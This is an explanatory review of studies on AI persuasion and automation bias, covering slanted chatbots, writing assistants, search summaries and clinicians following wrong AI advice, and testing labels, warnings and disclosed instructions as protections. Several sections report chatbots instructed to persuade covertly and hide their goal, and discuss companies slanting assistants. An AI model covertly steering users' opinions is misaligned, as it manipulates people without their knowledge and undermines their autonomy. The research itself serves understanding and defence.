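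People may be less guarded when they don't expect an argument. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which people resisted opposing views less when a chatbot presented them, because they saw it as less biased than a human source and less intent on persuading them. A chatbot keeps that advantage if it conceals its purpose, but may lose some of it if it openly argues for a position.

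### Paid participants and real voters

Other writers have noticed a similar gap between experiments and everyday life when the persuasion is overt. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models now out-persuade the best people. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers, the models moved opinions by about 5 points more. But Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because participants in such studies have agreed to pay attention to long, dense messages, and he suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

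Simon also regards persuasiveness as the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest, even though a language model can produce arguments for almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

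Tadepalli's most direct evidence comes from campaigns that used AI chatbots to text with voters before the 2026 midterms. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

An hour is a demanding standard, since nine minutes were enough to shift opinions in the experiments. But the low reply rate still limits the effect. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, about the average in the large British experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.17 points. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

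Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and they would already have picked up any voters the advertisements had won over earlier in the campaign. Seeing an AI-generated advertisement is also different from talking with an AI. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Those operations failed to find an audience, so we can infer little from them about what would have happened if they had.

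Tadepalli limits his argument to directly communicated information and opinions. He notes that an AI in charge of a platform could also influence people by manipulating what the platform recommends.

### When users start the conversation

A campaign's chatbot has to interrupt a voter who would rather be doing something else, whereas someone who asks an assistant to finish a paragraph or summarise a page of search results is already paying attention and is probably inclined to trust the answer. Tadepalli counts trust in the AI among the things that make experiments easy, but people also bring that trust to their everyday assistants.

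Kalla's experiment avoids this problem because participants used the chatbot for their own purposes, but it tested only one kind of influence on one policy. The chatbot argued, whereas a writing assistant supplies words that the user may adopt, and a search summary presents selected facts before the reader has seen any others. If people partly infer their opinions from what they have written, accepting a few suggested sentences into an essay might affect them more than reading the same sentences in a chatbot's reply.

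The choice of policy could also matter. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had people write stories with an AI, the shift was more than three times as large on satellite security as on science funding. But Kalla's participants could be persuaded on the economic policy, since one open conversation changed their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. A more serious concern is that this policy may have come up less often than other subjects would. People ask chatbots about their health, purchases and work, and a chatbot slanted on one of those subjects would have many more opportunities to influence them.

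Shopping is the clearest case where Kalla's explanation for the small effect doesn't apply, because a person who asks an AI to help choose a product raises the relevant subject every time. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied this situation with 2,012 people, who picked an e-book to receive using either a search engine or one of five leading models. The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen a fifth of the catalogue to promote.

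The explanation does apply to many of the suggestions and summaries in the earlier experiments. A writing assistant's slant on the death penalty can affect people only when they write about the death penalty, and a search summary about raw milk can affect only people who search for raw milk. Few people do either in a typical month. A defender of Kalla's view could therefore argue that laboratory studies of latent persuasion overstate everyday influence for the same reason that studies of overt persuasion do.

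However, many of the few people who search for raw milk are probably deciding whether to drink it. Suppose 1% of the population reads a slanted summary and their opinions shift by 0.25 standard deviations. The population average would shift by only 0.0025 standard deviations, which no survey could detect, but the slant would have reached many of the people whose decision depended on the answer. A population average is therefore a poor measure of the risk from bad health advice, although it is a good measure of the risk to an election, where everybody's opinion counts equally.

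Kalla's custom-built chatbot may also have had less access to people's lives than the assistants they normally use, since some participants presumably kept asking other systems some of their questions. A slant in an assistant that handles a person's email, searches and documents would have more chances to appear, although most of those tasks would still be unrelated to any given policy.

### Small shifts across many users

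*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* argues that even subtle effects could add up, because billions of people increasingly rely on chatbots for guidance. If Kalla's estimate of one percentage point held across 100 million users, about a million would give a different answer to a yes-or-no question about the policy. If a vote followed the same pattern, one voter in a hundred switching sides would change the margin by two points, enough to reverse a close result.

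The calculation assumes that everyone's views shift in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other, so most of its influence would cancel out in the national average. The shifts would add up only if one widely used model leaned consistently in one direction, or if several models leaned the same way.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* uses the term "manufactured consensus" for the worry about chatbots that use one persona with everyone, and suggests that varying the persona might help. Evidence that models share a political lean is mixed. The five newer models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested all leaned liberal on balance, but three of five models recommended Japan's conservative governing party.

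An unintended lean would probably have less effect than Kalla's chatbot, which had instructions to argue. The models in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment had no measurable influence when they behaved naturally. The one-point figure is more relevant to a company that deliberately tells a popular assistant to favour one side. Such a company could presumably have more effect than Kalla's chatbot by having the assistant raise the subject itself, but users would then be more likely to notice.

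### How long a shift lasts

Even a large shift in opinion may not matter by election day if it fades within hours. The experiments with slanted writing assistants and search summaries don't show how long the shifts last, because Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and Xu and their colleagues all measured opinions soon after people had used the AI. An effect of 0.2 or 0.25 measured a few minutes after use could be gone by the next morning.

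There is better evidence on overt persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured people's opinions again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The immediate effect was about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of it, or roughly 4 points, remained.

Other studies of open argument also found effects that lasted for weeks. PsyPost reports that when Lin and colleagues contacted voters weeks after conversations about election candidates, about a third of the shift remained. The conversations were less than half as persuasive when the chatbots could not use facts and evidence. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points and that the effects lasted a month.

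These results may overstate how long the effects of suggestions last. Someone who has heard two dozen facts about a policy can recall some of them a month later and reach the same conclusion again. A person who accepted three phrases from autocomplete, or read a hundred words at the top of a search page, has much less to remember.

Research on partisan media is a closer comparison for slanted summaries, since a partisan article also influences readers largely through what it emphasises. In three studies that measured opinions repeatedly, *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. An AI summary could therefore plausibly still influence someone several days later, although an article contains more than a summary and its readers may recognise its source.

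*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* measured the influence of a hidden slant after a delay. Researchers recruited 54 young people at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Of the other 53, 47 returned after about two weeks. Participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot had instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5.

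The chatbot's arguments for leniency reduced the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. It argued for strictness with only 26 people, who had initially given some acts low ratings. Their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 at the follow-up. The larger effect sizes at the follow-up come from these small further changes.

That growth is probably not real. Neither of the later changes was statistically significant, and ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had discussed neutrally had also begun to drift. Measured as a proportion of the first rating, people had moved in the intended direction by 10.7 percentage points more than in the neutral scenarios right after the conversation, and by 12.8 points more two weeks later. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the behaviour was small from the start and had disappeared by then.

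Even a shift that only held steady for two weeks would be remarkable, since in earlier research cited in the paper, the influence of other people's opinions wore off within about three days. Participants rated the same scenarios each time, so one possible explanation is that some remembered the answer they gave after the conversation and repeated it.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme when people answer again. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to move anyway. The neutral scenarios are an imperfect check because their average rating was 5.4, so movements towards the middle from above and below would largely cancel out. The paper reports additional analyses that ruled this explanation out. Even so, the chatbot was following an instruction to change people's minds over several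 turns of conversation, so the result is weak evidence of how long the effect of an ordinary assistant's emphasis lasts.

For some decisions, the influence doesn't have to last. A first number that raises someone's offer for a used car only needs to work until the sale. A shopper who buys a headset after reading a flattering summary has spent the money even if her enthusiasm is gone by evening. Duration matters more for political opinions, which people usually act on weeks or months after forming them. It also matters when people learn a habit from an AI, as with the participants who kept making a diagnostic system's errors after the researchers switched it off.

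Fading could also explain part of the contrast in Kalla's experiment. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect was probably fresh when participants reported their attitudes, while some of the hidden arguments were up to two months old. But if 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the effect of the stealthy chatbot. Fading therefore can't be the main explanation.

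It matters more for what would happen after the eight weeks. Suppose that users encounter the hidden argument at a steady rate, and that the effect of each encounter keeps shrinking to 40% of its size every month. After two months, only 16% of the earliest influence is left, and new encounters do little more than replace what fades. The total would level off at

0.034 / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.040

standard deviations, however long people went on using the chatbot. If nothing faded, the effect would grow in proportion to time and reach about 0.22 after a year, as much as the writing assistants achieved in one sitting. The truth could lie anywhere between these figures, because opinion shifts may fade quickly at first and then leave a remainder that hardly fades at all. Experiments may not be able to settle the matter soon. Baum and colleagues estimate that detecting a build-up from repeated doses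 of partisan media would take an unrealistic number of participants.

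## Who is moved more: expertise, familiarity and trust

The average shift can be small even when some people shift a lot. For example, a stealthy chatbot might greatly change the judgment of one user in eleven and leave the rest unmoved. Researchers therefore look for moderators (traits or conditions that make an effect larger or smaller) to find out who is affected most. The most obvious candidate is expertise.

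Expertise can mean skill at a task, familiarity with a topic or knowledge of AI. A radiologist can be very good at reading mammograms but know little about water fluoridation and nothing about how companies train language models. Her skill lets her check an AI's reading of a mammogram against her own. If she were familiar with the fluoridation debate, she would already have met most of the points in a slanted summary of it. Knowing more about AI might lead her to expect mistakes, but it wouldn't tell her which answers are wrong.

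### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied task skill with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure that matters because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too little tumour. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

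A statistical model of the pathologists' second estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's estimates. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The AI's weights resemble the weight on advice, so the pathologists seem to have moved a little less than halfway towards the AI. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people usually move about 30% of the way towards advice, and moving 50% is generally reasonable when the advice is independent of their own estimate.

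The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because nobody judged the images twice without it. A pathologist who misjudged an image the first time would tend to get closer to the truth on a second look, and therefore closer to an accurate AI, even if she ignored its estimate. The same problem affects the comparison between judgments made with and without the countdown. Without the AI, the hurried estimates were off by 15.3 percentage points on average and the unhurried ones by 13.6, so the hurried ones had more room to improve. It also made sense for people to rely more on the AI when their own estimates were worse.

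With the AI's advice, the average error fell to 12.2 points under the countdown and 11.7 without it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments (about 7%), someone who had been on the right side followed the AI to the wrong one, and in 29 the AI corrected a mistake. The advice therefore made estimates more accurate on average but did not improve this decision.

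More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted people into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and scored their reliance from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience. Since only two people had under 5 years' experience and three had 10 to 15, this result comes mainly from comparing eight people in the second band with 15 in the top one.

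The reliance score also has a flaw that could produce the same pattern. It counts any change between the two estimates, whichever direction it goes. Someone who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the advice, and her weight on advice is −0.5. Her reliance score is

|30 − 40| / (|30 − 60| + |30 − 40|) = 10 / 40 = 0.25

A pathologist whose estimates vary a lot from day to day would seem to rely on the AI even if she ignored it. Experienced pathologists may seem to rely on it less simply because their estimates are more consistent.

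Self-confidence had a weaker relation to reliance. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, went with a reliance score 0.03 lower, a borderline significant difference. Each extra point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate went with a score 0.08 higher. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI align with it more, but people may also feel surer because their answers are close to the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output. Their most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

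### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues had few beginners to compare with the experts, but several studies of radiologists deliberately recruited people at different levels. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

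| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists disagreed with correct suggestions about 18% of the time and with wrong ones at least 45% of the time, so they could partly tell the two apart. Still, their accuracy was 37 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Participants had also seen it get ten out of ten right before it began to err in 30% of cases. Some of their trust was therefore a reasonable response to a misleading record, as with Rastogi's supposedly 85% accurate model.

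Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, but did not compare either with unaided readings. A beginner who would classify only half of the images correctly on her own gains a great deal from a right suggestion and has little knowledge with which to reject a wrong one. The differences in the table therefore reflect skill as well as willingness to follow the AI.

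In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, once with a commercial AI system and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Without the AI, both the inexperienced and the very experienced radiologists rated 63.3% of these harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm. With the AI's false alarms on the screen, the figure fell to 23.3% for the inexperienced radiologists and stayed the same for the very experienced ones.

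Beginners also benefited more from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, while neither of the more experienced groups improved significantly. A beginner who had learned to distrust the system would have raised fewer false alarms but might have missed more aneurysms. Following up a false alarm also didn't necessarily mean believing it, since two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up for legal reasons even if they doubted the finding.

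Experience seems to have protected trainee radiologists almost completely from misleading AI estimates in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty trainees read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. When the estimate was misleading, the share of correct recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among trainees in their first three years, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among those in their fourth or fifth year. The senior trainees' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among the juniors.

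The senior trainees' resistance is surprising, given that qualified radiologists lost 37 points in the mammography experiment, but the difference between the tasks may explain it. A written report describes what the image contains, so anyone who knows the rules can see that a 20% risk doesn't fit the description of a malignant lump. Someone reading a real mammogram has to find the lump first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Experience would then help mainly by making answers easier to check, so it would help less where checking is hard for everyone.

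The effect of a wrong suggestion also depends on the kind of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten mammography readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Where it had raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21%. A reader can examine a spot the AI has marked and dismiss it, but nothing prompts her to look again at an unmarked one. Eye-tracking gives this some support, since the readers' eyes stopped slightly less often on images with a missed cancer. Everyone did the AI round second, though, so practice may account for some of the improvement on false alarms.

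Language models can mislead qualified doctors as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with the planted errors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18 percentage points less often. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large.

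### Familiarity with the issue and trust in AI

Skill protects a radiologist because she can compare the AI's answer with what she sees in the image. Someone reading a one-sided summary about raw milk usually has no such evidence to inspect, but may remember points the summary leaves out. Xu and colleagues asked participants to rate, on six-point scales, how familiar they were with the health effects of the product or practice and how much they trusted AI to give accurate information. They then tested whether the effect of the slanted search summaries depended on familiarity or trust.

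The table shows how much a summary's effect changes with each extra point of familiarity or trust. A negative number means a weaker effect for summaries of benefits, which raise opinions, and a stronger effect for summaries of harms, which lower them.

| Outcome | Familiarity, benefits | Familiarity, harms | Trust, benefits | Trust, harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | −0.19 | not significant | +0.25 | not significant |
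| Intention | −0.20 | −0.11 (not significant) | +0.22 | −0.16 |
| Policy support | −0.09 (not significant) | not significant | +0.12 (not significant) | −0.17 |

Familiarity considerably weakened the effect of summaries of benefits. These summaries raised attitudes by 0.375 points on average, but would have almost no effect on someone two points more familiar than the average participant. Summaries of harms changed familiar people's attitudes about as much as anyone else's, and their intentions perhaps slightly more.

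Xu and colleagues explain the first result by novelty, since a reader who has never heard that raw milk might prevent allergies learns something new. It is less clear why novelty shouldn't matter for harms, but perhaps warnings work partly by reminding people of a danger they already know about. The difference could also come from the control group of 396 people, which both kinds of summary share. If the familiar people in that group happened to be unusually keen on the products, familiarity would seem to weaken summaries of benefits and strengthen warnings, which is the pattern in the results for intentions.

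People who trusted AI more moved further up after reading about benefits and further down after reading about harms. A peculiarity of the control group can't explain this so easily, because it would push both results in the same direction. A summary of benefits detectably changed attitudes only among people who rated their trust above about 3.4 out of 6.

However, participants answered both questions after seeing the page, which may have affected their answers. Somebody who has just read a summary may feel more familiar with the subject, and somebody who found it convincing may report more trust in AI.

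Other experiments only partly agree. In the ranked-choice voting study, people who already knew the system shifted less. But when Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the participants who had known nothing about the political topic, the partisan chatbots' effects were about as large as in the full sample. These participants made up 53% to 75% of each group, so the two analyses largely overlap and a modest difference could be hard to see. On trust, Xu's result conflicts with *The As-If Machine*, where people with a low opinion of AI shifted about as much as people with a high one. A story that someone helped write may depend less on the AI's credibility than a list of health claims does.

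### Knowledge of AI

Fisher and colleagues report that people who knew more about AI were slightly less affected by the partisan chatbots, and they recommend AI education partly for this reason. Their data hardly support this claim. After both tasks, participants compared their knowledge of AI with the general public's, and 120 of the 299 said they knew more than most people or knew a lot. Of the 12 tests the researchers ran across the two tasks, one was significant and two came close.

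With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result when nothing is going on is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Fisher and colleagues also didn't test whether the chatbot's effect was smaller among people who knew more, which is the test needed to find out whether knowledge protects people. They tested whether people who knew more changed their opinions differently overall, whichever chatbot they had used. The one significant result was that, among Democrats discussing conservative causes, those who said they knew more about AI became more liberal than the others. The researchers assumed that this difference was the same with all three chatbots. For people who used the liberal chatbot, it means moving further in the direction of the chatbot's slant. Accounting for AI knowledge hardly changed the estimated effects of the chatbots.

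Among Democrats, those who claimed more knowledge were about six years younger on average than the others, and among Republicans they were better educated and more often men. Even a clear difference between the groups might therefore have been caused by something other than knowledge.

### Prior opinion and party

In Fisher's experiment, political opinions often didn't protect people from the opposing chatbot's influence, even though partisans have a reason to reject the other side's arguments. On conservative causes, members of both parties moved towards the opposing chatbot's side. On those causes, the conservative chatbot had no detectable extra effect on Republicans, probably because many already agreed and had little room to move.

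The budget task is harder to interpret. Compared with the neutral chatbot, a chatbot that shared a participant's politics significantly changed all four budget items in both parties, while an opposing chatbot significantly changed two. But the largest average changes that Fisher and colleagues describe occurred with opposing chatbots. Opposing chatbots clearly had an effect, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it was weaker or stronger than the effect of chatbots that shared the participant's politics.

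Party affiliation poorly predicted people's initial opinions on the topics. Few politicians talk about the Lacey Act or covenant marriage, so partisans have rarely heard their party's position on them. One Republican initially supported laws that allow more apartment buildings because they would help people who can't afford to buy a house. After the conservative chatbot raised overcrowding, traffic and falling property values, the participant ended up strongly opposed. This was a move towards the position that the researchers regarded as typical of Republicans.

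People may be more resistant on subjects where they know their side's position. Some of the Trump supporters in Potter's study ended up liking Biden less, and people who disagreed with the social media writing assistant accepted less of its text. Neither study randomly assigned people's opinions, and people with firm prior views may also know more about the subject, so the effects of opinion and familiarity are hard to separate.

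### Why the differences are hard to pin down

Finding out who is swayed more takes far more data than finding out whether people are swayed at all. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, familiar and unfamiliar, each half's estimate comes from half as many people, and the difference between the estimates contains the error in both. That difference has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

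Xu and colleagues had 2,004 participants and estimated the effect of benefit summaries at 0.375 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.18. If the participants were split evenly into two groups, the margin for the difference between the groups would be about ±0.36, so one group would have to move almost 0.4 points further than the other for the difference to exceed that margin. Studies of clinicians are much smaller. Kim and colleagues had three radiologists at each level of experience, so one unusually cautious beginner could have changed the result considerably.

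Researchers who test many combinations can also find something by luck. Xu and colleagues ran 24 tests of familiarity and trust, including those on where the summary appeared. Six were significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, so at least one of the six effects is probably real. Only the link between trust and the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes remains significant after a strict correction for 24 tests. Xu and colleagues labelled these analyses exploratory, but they also described results with p-values of 0.12 and 0.146 as "marginally significant", though both are well above the 5% threshold.

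The best-supported finding is that less experienced clinicians follow wrong AI advice more often. Studies have found this with mammograms, brain scans and written cases, and with different AI systems, and most of them measured experience without relying on self-ratings. The protection that experience gives ranges from partial to nearly complete. All of these studies concern medical tasks with a right answer, so they don't show that a political scientist would resist a slanted summary of a tax bill.

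Two experiments on different subjects offer suggestive evidence that familiarity matters, with an unexplained exception for warnings. Trust in AI made a difference in one large experiment but not in another. There is no good evidence that knowledge of AI protects people. To get better evidence on all three, researchers would need to measure these traits before people see any AI output, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did with opinions, and commit in advance to testing one or two of them in a sample several times larger.

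## Whether labels, warnings and training protect people

A company can't give users years of professional experience before they use its chatbot, but it can easily disclose that the chatbot is an AI, that it may be slanted, or what instructions it has. Lawmakers have focused on the first disclosure, perhaps because it is the easiest to make and check. In experiments, telling people that they are dealing with an AI has done little to reduce persuasion.

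### Telling people that the source is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from about −1.7 to +2.0, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the effect.

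Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. But 31% of those who saw no author named also thought an AI had written the message, so the two groups differed less than they seem to. The word "expert" may also have made the label more flattering than a legal notice would be.

The result also holds in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out the labels changing the shift by more than 3.7 points in either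 direction.

The likely reason is that the label gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

A label might have more effect when people would otherwise think they were talking to a person, but it might make them easier to persuade, which regulators might not want. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought their partner was a chatbot, and others thought it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

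In Tomaino's pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in raising objections. People who raise fewer objections have fewer counterarguments to weigh against the other side's case.

Tomaino's finding may not apply to every subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether or not people knew it was an AI. Perhaps people who have often defended a theory will argue with anyone, whereas few care enough about exercise times to argue with a machine. If the finding holds for politics, labelling a campaign's text messages could make the voters who keep replying easier to persuade, but it could also make more voters stop replying. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't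 measure that because they required everyone to complete at least two exchanges.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on AI labels. The researchers worked with an Asian car-selling website and randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different summaries of customer reviews. Some summaries gave a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others gave only its strengths. Each summary had the label "AI-Generated", the label "Human Editor-Generated", or no label.

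| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments, as a share of cars viewed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 2.41% | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

When the summaries were balanced, the AI label increased requests for appointments but roughly halved purchases. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has processed many reviews, so they take both the praise and the criticism more seriously. The praise would make them more likely to visit the dealer, but the criticism would make them more reluctant to spend about $62,000.

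When summaries contained only praise, the label hardly changed purchases, from 85 to 87, and requests for appointments fell. If the label made summaries more credible, both should have risen. Shoppers may have found an AI summary without any criticism suspicious. The gap between 38 and 70 purchases is larger than chance usually produces, but both numbers are small and the team made several comparisons. The experiment shows that a label can affect expensive decisions, but not that it makes people better at judging what they read.

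### Warning people that the AI may be wrong or biased

In the second of their two co-writing experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's slant before they started writing and told others about it immediately after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

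Most participants called the assistant balanced, so the warned writers may have found its suggestions reasonable and concluded that there was nothing to correct. To undo the influence, people who heard about the slant afterwards would have had to know what they would have thought without the assistant.

The experiment may also have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings. If its 1,097 participants formed four equal groups (a control group, one with no warning and one for each kind of warning), the margin of error for comparing warned and unwarned writers would be about ±0.17 standard deviations, or somewhat less because the researchers knew people's earlier opinions. In the social media experiment, the assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment could easily miss the effect of a warning that halved a shift of that size.

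Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the notice that ChatGPT already carries in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Most of the 603 Americans in their first experiment read a one-sided ChatGPT article on trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some then saw the notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false before they read the article. Neither significantly reduced the article's influence, although the explanation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information.

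The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article with invented experts and statistics. A longer explanation of AI's faults again had no significant effect on the article's influence (d = 0.25). A short correction after the article, which told people that much of the evidence was incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory, significantly reduced that influence (d = 0.36). The two effects are too similar to show that the correction worked better. People who received both the explanation and the correction gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the false claims. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted the AI still didn't know enough economics to identify the flaws in its arguments.

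Telling people to check the AI's work doesn't reliably help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers asked some participants to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. In one of the four experiments, these participants did better than those who received only information. In the other three, they did no better or slightly worse.

A warning has helped more clearly where users could easily check the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) reused their task of classifying images of dark and light cells, in which a fictitious AI is always wrong about one kind of image. They told some of the 175 students that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, told others that 20% were wrong, and gave the rest no figure. The table shows how often students misclassified the images that the AI got wrong.

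| What students heard | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

The two figures mean the same thing, so any difference in how students responded to them is a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. Vicente and Matute emphasise this difference, but it wasn't statistically significant. The clearest result came in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when students who had heard "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who had heard no figure. The groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed.

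The warned students did not become worse at classifying the other images, so they weren't simply rejecting the AI's advice. The students who had heard no figure later estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They had evidently noticed its mistakes, but they still followed its errors more often than the warned students did. The warning may have helped by prompting people to keep checking, rather than by giving them information they couldn't find out themselves.

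In two further experiments, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. However, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

### Showing people the AI's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a much more informative card. Besides the AI label, the card informed participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it would use facts and expert opinions. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. A reminder banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

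Attitudes in this group moved by 6.3 points, half as much as in the group that got no disclosure. Everyone used the same chatbot, which had no information about which card they had seen, so it couldn't have changed its approach in response. The card reduced the estimated shift in attitudes for all 60 policies.

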